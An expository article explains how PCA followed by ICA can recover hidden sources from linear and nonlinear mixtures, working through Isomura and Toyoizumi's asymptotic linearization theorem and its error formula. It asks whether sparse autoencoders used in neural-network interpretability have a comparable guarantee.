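# Recovering Hidden Features from Neural Network Activations with PCA and ICA, and Whether Sparse Dictionaries Share the Guarantee

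## The problem of recovering hidden features from mixed signals

Blind source separation is the task of recovering hidden signals from measurements that mix them, without knowing how they were mixed. In the textbook case, two people talk in a room with two microphones. Each microphone picks up both voices, and the aim is to recover each voice separately. Engineers and neuroscientists also use blind source separation to clean recordings of brain activity, where every electrode picks up many processes at once.

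Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a neural network computes, face the same kind of problem. Each layer of a network turns an input into a vector of numbers, called the layer's activation. In a language model, each layer produces one such vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers usually assume that an activation encodes simpler variables called features. One feature might indicate whether the text is in French, and another whether the current word is inside a quotation. Researchers can't observe the features directly, so they have to infer them from the activations.

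In signal separation, the hidden variables are called sources, written s, and the map from sources to the measured vector x is called the mixing. In a neural network, features correspond to sources and an activation vector corresponds to x. How well this analogy holds is an empirical question, but the mathematics is easiest to understand when it holds exactly.

### Two sources, two measurements

The tutorial by Hyvärinen and Oja (1999), *Independent Component Analysis*, contains an example small enough to work through by hand. Two sources s₁ and s₂ are independent: the value of one gives no information about the value of the other. Each is spread evenly between −√3 and √3, which gives it mean 0 and variance 1. The measurements are

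x₁ = 2s₁ + 3s₂
x₂ = 2s₁ + s₂

or x = As for short, where the matrix A has columns (2, 2) and (3, 1). Plotted as points, many draws of (s₁, s₂) fill a square, and the corresponding (x₁, x₂) fill a parallelogram whose edges run along the two columns of A. Anyone who knew A could invert it and read off the sources. The observer has only the parallelogram.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the orthogonal directions along which the data vary most. These are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. Here x₁ has variance 13, x₂ has variance 5, and their covariance is 7, so the eigenvalues are about 17.1 and 0.94. The first principal direction lies at about 30 degrees to the horizontal axis, while the columns of A, which are the directions of the two sources, lie at 45 and 18 degrees. The first principal direction therefore matches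 neither source, and the coordinate along it is a near-even mix of the two, 2.73s₁ + 3.10s₂.

PCA is good at finding the right subspace. If a hundred microphones recorded the same two sources without noise, 98 of the 100 eigenvalues would be zero, and the eigenvectors for the other two would span the plane that the sources occupy. But the sources would still be mixed within that plane.

Whitening goes one step further and divides each principal coordinate by its standard deviation, so that all coordinates are uncorrelated and have unit variance. In the example this gives

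u₁ = 0.66s₁ + 0.75s₂
u₂ = 0.75s₁ − 0.66s₂

and the parallelogram becomes a square again, but a tilted one. The remaining mixing matrix is orthogonal, which means that only a rotation (perhaps with a reflection) separates u from s. In n dimensions a general mixing matrix has n² unknown entries and a rotation has n(n − 1)/2 free parameters, which is why Hyvärinen and Oja describe whitening as half of the solution.

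Variances and covariances cannot determine the rotation that remains after whitening. Rotating the whitened data by any angle leaves its coordinates uncorrelated with unit variance, so every angle fits these statistics equally well.

Independent component analysis (ICA) determines the angle by using the rest of the distribution. The coordinates of the tilted square are uncorrelated but not independent: when u₁ is at its maximum, the point is at a corner, where u₂ can have only one value. The dependence disappears when the square's edges line up with the axes. In practice, ICA algorithms look for the least Gaussian directions, because a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than its parts are. Excess kurtosis is one measure of non-Gaussianity. For a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1, it is the average of y⁴ minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for each of the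 two sources here. A mixture (cos θ)s₁ + (sin θ)s₂ has excess kurtosis −1.2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), which ranges from −1.2 for a single source to −0.6 for an even blend. For u₁ it is −0.61, so PCA's axis is close to the most Gaussian direction, and ICA has to rotate the axes by nearly 45° to reach the sources.

Kurtosis is a convenient but imperfect measure of non-Gaussianity. A few outliers can dominate it, and some non-Gaussian variables have zero excess kurtosis. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, gives the example of a variable that equals a or −a with probability one sixth each and is otherwise zero. The theory of ICA requires only that the sources are not Gaussian.

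If both sources are Gaussian, the whitened data form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, so no method can find the original axes. ICA can still find them if only one source is Gaussian, because the source directions are perpendicular after whitening and the others determine the last one. More generally, Comon proved in 1994 that if the mixing is linear and invertible and the sources are independent, with at most one of them Gaussian, then the distribution of x determines the sources up to order, sign and scale (and a constant shift, if the data are not centred).

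*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a short proof for sources with smooth densities. Suppose some rotation R of the whitened sources also yields independent outputs. The logarithm of the outputs' joint density is then a sum of functions of one variable each, so its mixed second derivatives are zero. The matrix RᵀΛR must therefore be diagonal at every data point, where Λ is the diagonal matrix of second derivatives of the sources' log-densities. For unit-variance Gaussians, these derivatives are all the same constant, so every rotation satisfies this condition. For non-Gaussian sources they vary, so there is a point at which the entries of Λ are all different. At that point, RᵀΛR is diagonal only if R just reorders the coordinates and flips signs.

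### What counts as recovery

Comon's theorem guarantees recovery of the sources only up to order, sign and scale, and this ambiguity is unavoidable. Doubling s₁ and halving the first column of A leaves x unchanged, as does swapping the two sources along with their columns. For most purposes this is enough, since a researcher can attach labels and units afterwards. An unknown rotation is much worse, because it leaves every coordinate a mixture of the sources.

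Statisticians call a model identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of data. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of the word when people apply it to neural networks. Statistical identifiability means that a method gives the same answer on every run, up to harmless changes. Structural identifiability means that the method recovers the variables that generated the data.

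PCA in the example above has the first property but not the second. Its eigenvalues are well separated, so with enough data every run returns the same two wrong directions. No method can have the second property without the first, because if every run finds the true directions, every run returns the same ones.

Researchers can measure agreement between runs without knowing the true features. Nelson and colleagues compared two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Matching the two copies' coordinates by reordering alone left an average error of 0.219, relative to the spread of the vectors. The best rigid transformation, computed from paired inputs, reduced the error to 0.150. ICA had no access to the pairing and reduced it to 0.202, about a quarter of that improvement. This is evidence that the copies share some structure ICA can detect, but it doesn't establish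 whether the shared axes are features in any deeper sense. ICA returns an output even when its model of the data is false, and Hyvärinen and Oja note that this output is then simply a set of strongly non-Gaussian directions.

### Why independence fails under nonlinear mixing

So far the mixing has been linear. If the mixing x = f(s) can be any smooth, invertible function, finding a transformation that makes the outputs independent is not enough to recover the sources. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) showed in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that unless the mixing is restricted, there are always infinitely many such transformations, and almost all of them give the wrong sources.

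Their construction builds on an older one by the mathematician Georges Darmois and can be applied to the same example. It keeps x₁ as the first "source". When x₁ = 0, the second measurement x₂ is spread evenly between −2.31 and 2.31; when x₁ = 6, it is spread evenly between 2.54 and 4.31. The construction replaces x₂ with y₂, its position within the range for the current x₁, where 0 is the bottom of the range and 1 is the top. For every value of x₁, y₂ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it is independent of x₁. The pair (x₁, y₂) therefore carries all the information in the data and consists of two independent variables, but x₁ is still the mixture 2s₁ + 3s₂ rather than one of the original sources.

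For general data, the position within the range becomes a conditional percentile, the probability that x₂ falls below its observed value given x₁. With more than two variables, the procedure repeats, replacing each new variable with its percentile given all the earlier ones. An appendix to *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) describes this recursion and compares it to Gram–Schmidt orthogonalization, the standard way of making vectors perpendicular one after another. There are infinitely many solutions because the data can first be rotated by any angle, and the same procedure then produces a different independent pair.

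Non-Gaussianity is no help here. As Hyvärinen and colleagues explain, one can stretch each false source until its distribution matches that of a true source exactly, and it remains false. Finding independent components and separating the sources are one task when the mixing is linear. They are two tasks when it is not, a point that Gresele and colleagues (2021) make in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*

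A guarantee for nonlinear mixtures therefore needs further assumptions. Many results use extra information about the sources, such as their behaviour over time or an observed label on which their distributions depend. Others restrict the mixing. Nelson and colleagues, for instance, prove that an autoencoder followed by ICA comes close to the true sources if the mixing nearly preserves distances. A third option is to restrict the method. Isomura and Toyoizumi, in *On the achievability of blind source separation for high-dimensional nonlinear source mixtures* (first circulated in 2018, published in 2021), argue that an encoder must be flexible enough to undo the mixing but not so flexible that it can also produce the false solutions. They allow only linear steps and prove that PCA followed by ICA still recovers independent sources from a nonlinear mixture under certain conditions, mainly that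 there are many sources and far more measurements than sources.

### More features than dimensions

Neural networks may not meet that last condition. A layer's activation has a fixed number of dimensions, and many interpretability researchers think the layer stores more features than it has dimensions, which is known as superposition. The features' directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so some must overlap.

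Even when the feature directions are known exactly, an activation may not determine the feature values. For example, three features in a plane could have directions 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2) and d₃ = (−½, −√3/2). These directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three feature values leaves the activation unchanged. The activation x = (1, 0) could therefore come from feature values (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 1) or (0, −1, −1). Forré makes the general point that with more sources than measurements, the mixing matrix has no inverse that could recover the sources, even where the data determine the matrix itself.

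Sparsity offers a way out. If only one feature is active at a time, (1, 0, 0) is the only candidate left. If two may be active, and values may be negative, (0, −1, −1) is back in the running, so the features must be sparse enough for the directions they have. The general model is

x = Dz, with few nonzero entries in z.

The columns of D form the dictionary, a set of K directions, where K is usually much larger than the activation's dimension N. The vector z is the sparse code, and its nonzero coefficients correspond to the directions that make up this activation. In practice the equality is approximate. Researchers know neither D nor z, and uniqueness theorems for dictionaries give conditions under which the data determine both.

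According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, a probabilistic version of dictionary learning differs from ICA in only two real ways. It has more components than measurements, and it includes noise. ICA relies on whitening to make the components' directions perpendicular, which is impossible when there are more components than measurements. Two measurements, for example, allow only two perpendicular axes.

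Finding the best sparse code is hard even for a known dictionary, because the number of possible combinations of active directions explodes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids the search by training a small network to guess the code in one pass. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, write the usual form as

z = σ(W(x − b)) (encoder)
x̂ = Dz + b′ (decoder)

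where W is a learned matrix, b and b′ are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. The popular choice for σ is TopK, which keeps the k largest entries and discards the rest, with k far smaller than K. Training adjusts W, D and the offsets to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² as small as possible on average over a large collection of activations. The decoder matrix D is then the dictionary, and researchers try to interpret its columns one by one as features.

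That loss doesn't include the true features, so an SAE with a wrong dictionary scores the same as one with the right dictionary if it reconstructs the activations equally well from equally sparse codes. Nelson and colleagues therefore treat agreement between training runs as a minimum requirement, because an SAE that finds different features in each run cannot be reliably finding the true ones.

PCA followed by ICA provably recovers the independent sources from certain nonlinear mixtures. Can these two linear methods also recover the real features from a neural network's activations? If the activations don't meet the conditions for that guarantee, is there a comparable guarantee that the features a sparse dictionary finds are the real ones?

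## How PCA separates the linear part of a nonlinear mixture

Isomura and Toyoizumi divide a nonlinear mixture into a part that is linear in the sources and a nonlinear part. The linear part varies strongly along a few directions in the space of measurements. The nonlinear part may have a similar total variance, but it is spread over many more directions, with little along each. PCA keeps the directions of largest variance, so it keeps the linear part and discards most of the nonlinear part. The result is close to a linear mixture, which ICA can separate.

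### The model of the mixing

There are N_s independent sources. All have the same distribution, which is symmetric around zero and has variance 1. The measurements are

x = B f(As + a)

The matrix A has N_f rows and N_s columns, so y = As is a list of N_f different linear mixtures of the sources. The vector a shifts each mixture by a small constant. The function f, which might be a cube or a step, then acts on each shifted mixture separately. Isomura and Toyoizumi call the resulting numbers bases. The matrix B combines the bases linearly into N_x measurements. The model is a neural network with the sources as input, one hidden layer of N_f units, and the data as output.

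The entries of A and a are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/N_s, so every y_i has a variance of about 1 however many sources there are. The theorem assumes that N_x equals N_f, that both are much larger than N_s, and that N_s is large.

Isomura and Toyoizumi call this model universal because networks of this shape can approximate practically any function. Cybenko proved in 1989 that such a network, with enough hidden units, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. Barron showed in 1993 that for sufficiently smooth functions the mean squared error falls at least as fast as 1/N_f. Rahimi and Recht later showed that the hidden weights can even be random, as long as B is fitted to the function. A network of this form can therefore approximate any mixing x = F(s) accurately for each measurement separately. However, the theorem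 also places an important restriction on B.

### Splitting each basis into a linear part and a remainder

For each basis, there is a linear function of the sources that predicts it with the smallest mean squared error. The matrix H collects the coefficients of these predictions. Because the sources are uncorrelated and have unit variance, each coefficient is just the covariance between a basis and a source:

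H = E[f sᵀ]

The remainder, φ = f − E[f] − Hs, is the error of the linear prediction. It is uncorrelated with every source but not independent of them, because the sources determine it completely.

The cube shows how this works. If y is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the covariance of y³ with y is E[y⁴] = 3, so the split is

y³ = 3y + (y³ − 3y)

The variance of y³ is 15, with 9 from the linear part and 6 from the remainder. The theorem doesn't require the nonlinearity to be mild. In most of Isomura and Toyoizumi's simulations, f is a step function and the nonlinear variance is about 0.6 times the linear variance.

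Theorists use the same split to study random-feature models, networks whose first layer is random and fixed. For example, *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (2022) writes a nonlinearity as the sum of a constant, a multiple of its input, and a part uncorrelated with that input.

Some functions, such as |y| and cos(y), have no linear part. They take the same value at −y as at y, so their covariance with y is zero. *On the Spectrum of Random Features Maps of High Dimensional Data* (2018) shows that, as a result, random features built with the absolute value cannot separate two high-dimensional Gaussian groups of data that differ only in their means. In the mixing model, such a function makes H nearly zero, so PCA has no signal to find. To simplify the calculation, Isomura and Toyoizumi assume that f is odd, meaning that f(−y) = −f(y), as is true of the cube and the step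 function.

Multiplying by B gives the split of the measurements, and with it the split of their covariance:

x − E[x] = BHs + Bφ
Cov[x] = BHHᵀBᵀ + BΣBᵀ

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of φ. There are no cross terms because φ and s are uncorrelated. The two terms are the signal covariance and the noise covariance, where "noise" loosely means the nonlinear effects of the sources, not measurement error.

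### Two tools for computing the covariances

Comparing the two pieces requires H and Σ, which the central limit theorem lets us compute without knowing the distribution of the sources. Each y_i is a weighted sum of N_s independent sources, none of which dominates, so when N_s is large, each y_i is close to Gaussian and each pair (y_i, y_j) is close to jointly Gaussian. The largest deviation from a Gaussian usually comes from skewness, but symmetric sources have no skewness. The next largest deviation is proportional to the sources' excess kurtosis divided by N_s. The evenly spread sources of the two-microphone example have an excess kurtosis of −1.2. With ten such sources, a typical y_i has an excess kurtosis of about −0.36, and with a hundred, about −0.036.

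So the sources must be non-Gaussian for ICA to work, while their mixtures must be nearly Gaussian for this argument about PCA to hold. Both can be true as long as many sources contribute to each mixture.

The other tool is a theorem that Bussgang published in 1952, in a report on distorted Gaussian signals. For a Gaussian variable y with mean 0 and variance 1,

E[f(y) y] = E[f′(y)]

The covariance between the input and the output of a nonlinear function equals the function's average slope. The Gaussian density p satisfies p′(y) = −y p(y), so the covariance, which is the integral of f(y) y p(y), equals minus the integral of f(y) p′(y). Integrating by parts turns this into the integral of f′(y) p(y), which is the average slope.

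For the whole vector of mixtures, the theorem becomes E[f yᵀ] = D AAᵀ, where D is a diagonal matrix holding the average slope of each basis. Since y = As, the left-hand side is also E[f sᵀ]Aᵀ, or HAᵀ. The columns of A are linearly independent, so Aᵀ cancels from both sides and leaves H = DA. The offsets in a are small, which makes all the average slopes nearly the same, so that

H ≈ E[f′] A

The linear part of the nonlinear layer is therefore the matrix A multiplied by a single number. For the cube, this number is E[3y²] = 3, as in the split above. For the step function, which jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, it is about 0.80.

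### The signal has a few large eigenvalues

By this formula, HHᵀ is approximately E[f′]² AAᵀ. AAᵀ has N_f rows and columns, but at most N_s of its eigenvalues are nonzero because A has only N_s columns. The nonzero eigenvalues are easier to estimate from the much smaller matrix AᵀA, which shares them. Each diagonal entry of AᵀA is a sum of N_f squared numbers that average 1/N_s, so it is close to N_f/N_s. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of products with random signs, which mostly cancel. So AᵀA is close to N_f/N_s times the identity matrix, and all N_s eigenvalues are of order N_f/N_s.

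Suppose there are 100 sources and 10,000 bases, so N_f/N_s is 100. Marchenko and Pastur's 1967 formula for the eigenvalues of random matrices then puts nearly all of them between 81 and 121. If f is the cube, the signal's eigenvalues are 9 times as large, between about 730 and 1,090.

### The noise spreads over many small ones

In the same example, each of the 10,000 remainders has a variance of about 6. If they were all uncorrelated, Σ would be 6 times the identity, with 10,000 eigenvalues of 6. The total variance of the noise would be 60,000, compared with 90,000 for the signal. But the signal's variance is concentrated in 100 directions, with about 900 in each, while the noise would have only 6 in each direction.

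Isomura and Toyoizumi explain this by imagining adding another random basis to a large system. Its linear part is a combination of the same N_s sources, so it adds variance within the subspace that the other linear parts already occupy. Its remainder is nearly uncorrelated with all the other remainders, so it mostly adds variance in a new direction. As the system grows, the signal therefore gains variance within the same subspace, while the noise spreads over more directions.

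This argument depends on the remainders being almost uncorrelated. With 10,000 of them, even tiny correlations might add up to a large eigenvalue. Any two mixtures y_i and y_j do have some correlation, because two random rows of A are not exactly perpendicular. It is typically of order 1/√N_s, or about 0.1 with 100 sources. To see how much of this correlation passes to the remainders, Isomura and Toyoizumi expand their covariance in powers of ρ, the covariance of y_i and y_j:

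Cov[φ_i, φ_j] = Σₙ E[φ_i⁽ⁿ⁾] E[φ_j⁽ⁿ⁾] ρⁿ / n!

The sum runs over n = 1, 2, 3, …, and φ_i⁽ⁿ⁾ is the nth derivative of φ_i with respect to y_i. The n = 1 term contains the average slope of the remainder, which is almost zero because H already accounts for the average slope of f. The n = 2 term contains the average curvature, which is zero for an odd function apart from a small effect of the offsets. The first sizeable term is therefore the one with ρ³. For the cube, two mixtures with a correlation of 0.1 have remainders with a correlation of only 0.001.

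A crude bound already settles the matter. Even if all the correlations in a row of Σ added up without cancelling, the sum would be of order N_f/N_s^1.5, which is smaller than the signal's N_f/N_s by a factor of √N_s. A more careful calculation gives

Σ ≈ (E[f²] − E[f′]²) I + (E[f‴]² / 2N_s)(AAᵀ + aaᵀ)

The first term spreads variance evenly over all N_f directions, and the second adds eigenvalues of order N_f/N_s². The largest eigenvalue of the noise is therefore of order max(1, N_f/N_s²).

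The AAᵀ term in this formula means that some of the noise lies in the same directions as the signal. This noise comes from expanding y_i³, which produces many products of three sources. The products in which one source appears squared add up to roughly 3(|s|²/N_s)y_i. Subtracting the linear part, 3y_i, leaves 3(|s|²/N_s − 1)y_i. The average of the squared sources, |s|²/N_s, is usually close to 1. When it is above or below 1, every basis gets slightly more or less of its own linear part. PCA can't remove this effect because it lies within the subspace that PCA keeps. The effect is small only because the average of many squared sources doesn't fluctuate much. In the example with 100 sources, the largest noise eigenvalue given by the formula is about 24 instead of 6, which is still far below 730.

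Research on random features derives a similar covariance in a different way. *Input-Label Correlation Governs a Linear-to-Nonlinear Transition in Random Features under Spiked Covariance* (2024) proves that, for Gaussian inputs with unusually high variance in one direction, the features' second-moment matrix is a linear part plus a multiple of the identity, up to an error that vanishes as the number of features grows.

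Many results in that field replace the nonlinear remainder with independent Gaussian noise, an idea that *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features* (2020) discusses as Gaussian equivalence. According to *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime* (2024), the components of the features are uncorrelated but not independent, since they are polynomials of increasing degree, yet ridge regression performs as it would with Gaussian ones. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) studies a regime where the replacement can break down. PCA needs a weaker assumption. Because it uses only covariances, the remainders can depend on one another in any way that leaves them nearly uncorrelated.

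### From the spectral gap to the theorem

So far the comparison concerns the bases, but an observer sees only x, after B has mixed them. If B is a rotation, nothing changes. Otherwise it might shrink some of the signal's directions or stretch some of the noise's. The theorem therefore requires that the signal still dominates after B has acted:

min eig[HᵀBᵀBH] ≫ max eig[BΣBᵀ]

The left-hand side is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the signal covariance, and the right-hand side is the largest eigenvalue of the noise covariance. Before B acts, the ratio of the first to the second is on the order of the smaller of N_f/N_s and N_s. B can reduce this ratio by at most a factor of r, where r is the largest eigenvalue of BᵀB divided by the smallest. The inequality therefore holds if both N_f/N_s and N_s are much larger than r. Isomura and Toyoizumi call B sufficiently isotropic if r stays below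 a fixed bound, which may be large, as the dimensions grow.

When the inequality holds, the eigenvalues of Cov[x] show a spectral gap, with N_s large ones above it and small ones below, so counting the eigenvalues above the gap gives the number of sources. Their eigenvectors span nearly the same subspace as the columns of BH, which are the directions in which the sources move the data linearly. Noise tilts the eigenvectors' subspace by at most the ratio of the noise eigenvalue to the signal eigenvalue. Noise with equal variance in every direction doesn't tilt it at all, because it adds the same amount to every eigenvalue and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged.

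Because the signal's eigenvalues are close together, the noise can easily rotate the individual eigenvectors within the subspace. This does no harm, since only the subspace matters. PCA's axes would not match the sources even without noise, as the two-microphone example showed.

The next step is to project the data onto this subspace and whiten it. Call the combined matrix W and the result u = W(x − E[x]). Whitening gives u the identity matrix as its covariance, and almost all of the variance in the subspace comes from the signal, BHs. So the matrix WBH must satisfy (WBH)(WBH)ᵀ ≈ I. In other words, it is approximately an orthogonal matrix, Ω, which is a rotation and perhaps a reflection. This gives the asymptotic linearization theorem:

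u = Ω(s + ε), where ε = (BH)⁺Bφ

The matrix (BH)⁺ is the pseudoinverse of BH. It recovers s from BHs and maps everything perpendicular to the signal's subspace to zero. The vector ε is the linearization error, the portion of the nonlinear part that remains after the projection. Its variance in any direction is at most the largest noise eigenvalue divided by the smallest signal eigenvalue. When the nonlinearity is the cube, B is a rotation, and there are 100 sources and 10,000 bases, this bound is 24/730, or about 3 per cent of a source's variance. The error tends to zero as N_s and N_f/N_s both grow.

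The remaining problem, finding the rotation Ω, is linear. If the sources are not Gaussian, Comon's theorem guarantees that ICA recovers them up to order and sign.

ICA relies on the sources being independent, while PCA works if they are uncorrelated and their mixtures are close to Gaussian. Isomura and Toyoizumi note that PCA can still recover a linear mixture of sources with higher-order correlations if these correlations average out to zero as the number of sources grows.

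### How the method avoids false sources

Darmois's percentile construction is one way to get independent variables that are not the true sources. Another is to transform each source separately to make it Gaussian, rotate the result, and then transform each coordinate to have any distribution. The rotation keeps the Gaussians independent, so the new variables are also independent, but each one mixes several of the original sources.

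PCA followed by ICA can't produce the false sources from a mixture that meets the theorem's conditions, because the false sources are nonlinear functions of s. After PCA, the data are close to a linear transformation of s, and ICA only rotates them.

Restricting the encoder also makes learning easier. Isomura and Toyoizumi require the true solution to be a stable fixed point of the learning procedure that most starting points lead to. A large nonlinear network may get stuck in a solution whose outputs are not even independent. PCA avoids this problem because an eigenvalue decomposition finds the subspace directly.

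They also argue that, in the limit of large dimensions, only one set of sources is compatible with the theorem's conditions. Suppose that false sources s″ could generate the same data through a second model, x = B′f′(A′s″ + a′), that also met those conditions. PCA gives the same u for both models because u depends only on x. By the theorem, u would then be close to a rotation of s and also to a rotation of s″, which is impossible if s″ is a nonlinear function of s.

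This argument also shows that the model's universality doesn't imply that PCA and ICA can undo any mixing. If the model can approximate any mixing, it can also approximate the map from the false sources to the data. The two descriptions can't both meet the theorem's conditions, so the one with false sources must violate a condition, for instance by needing a B that is far from isotropic. The guarantee comes from the conditions, above all the isotropy of B, and an observer who has only x can't inspect B. A spectral gap doesn't prove that the conditions hold, because a linear mixture of the false sources in many measurements would show just as clear a gap, and PCA and ICA would then return the false sources.

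### Learning both steps with Hebbian rules

As neuroscientists, Isomura and Toyoizumi were also interested in whether a brain could carry out this procedure. Hebbian rules, which change the strength of a connection according to the joint activity of the two cells it joins, exist for both PCA and ICA.

For PCA they use Oja's subspace rule. If u = W(x − E[x]) is the output of a linear network, the rule changes the weights in proportion to

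E[u (x − E[x] − Wᵀu)ᵀ]

The product of u and x strengthens connections between inputs and outputs that are active together. The term Wᵀu is the network's reconstruction of its input, and subtracting it keeps the weights from growing without limit. The weights stop changing when the outputs are uncorrelated with the reconstruction error. From a random start, the network learns the subspace of the leading principal components, up to a rotation.

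For ICA they use a rule due to Amari and colleagues. It takes the output of the first network and multiplies it by a second weight matrix V to give ũ. The change in V is proportional to

(I − E[g(ũ)ũᵀ]) V

where g is a function derived from an assumed distribution of the sources (minus the derivative of its log-density). Learning stops when g(ũ_i) is uncorrelated with ũ_j for every pair of different outputs, which is true if the outputs are independent. If the assumed distribution were a standard Gaussian, g(ũ) would simply be ũ, and the rule would do no more than whiten the data. With a non-Gaussian distribution, g is nonlinear, and the rule can detect dependence that correlations miss.

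In simulations with 100 sources and a step function for f, Oja's rule became as accurate as a direct eigenvalue decomposition after enough samples, and Amari's rule then separated the sources. Neither rule uses any information about f. Isomura and Toyoizumi suggest that the nervous system may exploit the same effect, since the retina has about 100 million rod cells, presumably far more than the number of separate causes to be identified. They concede that other learning rules, which need only the signals directly available at each synapse, are more biologically plausible, and that a single layer of neurons with such a rule can perform both PCA and ICA.

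## How large the remaining error is, and when the recovery fails

By the asymptotic linearization theorem, PCA turns the data into a rotation of s + ε, where the error ε shrinks to zero as the dimensions grow. Real data have finite dimensions, so in practice the size of ε matters. For an odd f, symmetric sources and a sufficiently isotropic B, Isomura and Toyoizumi derive its covariance to leading order:

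Cov[ε] ≈ (N_s/N_f)(E[f²]/E[f′]² − 1)(I + Δ) + (E[f‴]² / (2N_s E[f′]²)) I

The averages run over a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1, and the matrix Δ depends on B. If ICA then finds the right rotation, each diagonal entry of Cov[ε] is the mean squared error of one recovered source. The sources have variance 1, so an entry of 0.05 is 5 per cent of the source's variance.

### Leakage and shared scale

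The term with N_s/N_f measures leakage. The nonlinear remainder φ spreads over about N_f directions, and PCA keeps N_s of them, so it retains roughly N_s/N_f of the remainder's variance. The factor E[f²]/E[f′]² − 1 is the ratio of nonlinear to linear variance, which is 0.57 for the step function and 0.67 for the cube.

Δ is the extra leakage that B causes by stretching some directions more than others. It equals Uᵀ(BᵀB − I)²U, where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors with the same span as the columns of A. If B is a rotation, Δ is zero. If B multiplies the variance by 1.5 in half of the directions and by 0.5 in the other half, Δ is about 0.25 times the identity, and leakage rises by a quarter. If the entries of B are independent Gaussians with variance 1/N_f, Δ is the identity and leakage doubles.

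The other term doesn't contain N_f, so more measurements can't reduce it. It comes from noise within the signal's subspace. With the cube, this noise exaggerates every source when |s|²/N_s is above 1. The step function has the opposite effect. Doubling every source leaves the sign of every mixture unchanged, so apart from the effect of the small offsets, the data contain no information about the length of s. Even with unlimited measurements, PCA returns a vector that points in the direction of s but always has length √N_s. The resulting scale error makes the method underestimate every source when the sources are larger than usual as a group.

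### The formula in numbers

For the step function, E[f²] = 1. The function has no ordinary derivative at zero, but integration by parts gives E[f′] = E[f(y)y] and E[f‴] = E[f(y)(y³ − 3y)], and both of these averages have the square 2/π. With a Gaussian B, the mean squared error per source is then

(π − 2)N_s/N_f + 1/(2N_s) ≈ 1.14 N_s/N_f + 0.5/N_s

| Sources N_s | Bases N_f | Leakage | Scale error | Total |
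|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.050 | 0.061 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.114 | 0.005 | 0.119 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.016 |
| 18 | 768 | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 768 | 0.149 | 0.005 | 0.154 |

With 100 sources and 10,000 bases, the error of 0.016 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.99 between each source and its estimate.

The rows with 768 bases use the width of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. Isomura and Toyoizumi did not apply their formula to language models, so these rows are an extrapolation. When the number of bases is fixed, adding sources increases leakage but reduces the scale error. With 768 bases, the total error reaches its minimum of 0.055 at about 18 sources, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.97. If B were a rotation, the minimum would be about 0.039, at 26 sources. These figures are rough because the formula is accurate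 only for large N_s, and 18 is not large. They also assume that the activations come from a mixture of this kind.

### The simulations

Isomura and Toyoizumi tested the method on artificial data with known sources. They drew the sources from a uniform distribution and the entries of A, B and a from a Gaussian. They compared systems with different numbers of sources, including 10 and 100, and repeated each error measurement with 20 random draws of the whole system.

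With 100 sources and the step function, the outputs matched the sources more closely as N_x grew. The method also separated the sources when f was the cube or the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

The mean squared error fell in inverse proportion to N_x/N_s and levelled off at around N_x = N_s². The formula predicts this, since leakage drops below the scale error when N_x exceeds about 2.3N_s², and further measurements then make little difference.

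With ten sources, the formula overestimated the error. Isomura and Toyoizumi say this is because mixtures of only ten evenly spread sources are not close enough to Gaussian. The error moved towards the predicted value when they drew the sources from a truncated normal distribution, which is closer to Gaussian. They add that the discrepancy disappears when the number of sources, N_s, is large.

This last point probably needs a qualification, because the vector's length is lost. With the step function and unlimited measurements, the error is about a quarter of the variance of |s|²/N_s, or (κ + 2)/(4N_s), where κ is the sources' excess kurtosis. For κ = 0 this is 1/(2N_s), as in the formula. For uniformly distributed sources, κ is −1.2 and the error is 0.2/N_s, so the formula's scale error is 2.5 times too large. The difference shrinks as N_s grows, but the ratio stays the same. For heavy-tailed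 sources, such as features that are rarely active, the formula's scale error is too small. With κ = 10, the actual scale error would be six times the formula's value.

### What the proof covers

The proof covers only the case where N_x = N_f ≫ N_s ≫ 1 and A and a are Gaussian. The eigenvalue results and the error formula also require an odd f and symmetric sources. The evidence for the ReLU and for systems with only ten sources comes from simulations. Isomura and Toyoizumi also report, without proof, similar behaviour "in some cases" when N_x is larger than N_f, or when N_f is not much larger than N_s.

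The Gaussian B used in the simulations doesn't meet the simplest form of the isotropy condition either. A large square matrix of random numbers shrinks a few directions almost to nothing, so the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of BᵀB has no fixed bound as the matrix grows. The method still works because the signal's directions are random relative to B and are very unlikely to align with the ones B shrinks. With the step function, 100 sources and 10,000 bases, the signal's eigenvalues lie between about 40 and 95 after multiplication by B, while those of the noise stay below about 2, so the inequality required for the theorem holds.

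### Even nonlinearities

An even f such as |y| gives PCA no linear signal, and other methods may do no better. For example, if f(y) = y² and the offsets are zero, the sources s and −s produce identical data, so no method can tell them apart. The average of all the bases is close to |s|²/N_s, so PCA's leading component is the overall size of the sources, which is the information that the step function hides. The rest of the variance comes mostly from products such as s₁s₂, of which there are 4,950 with 100 sources.

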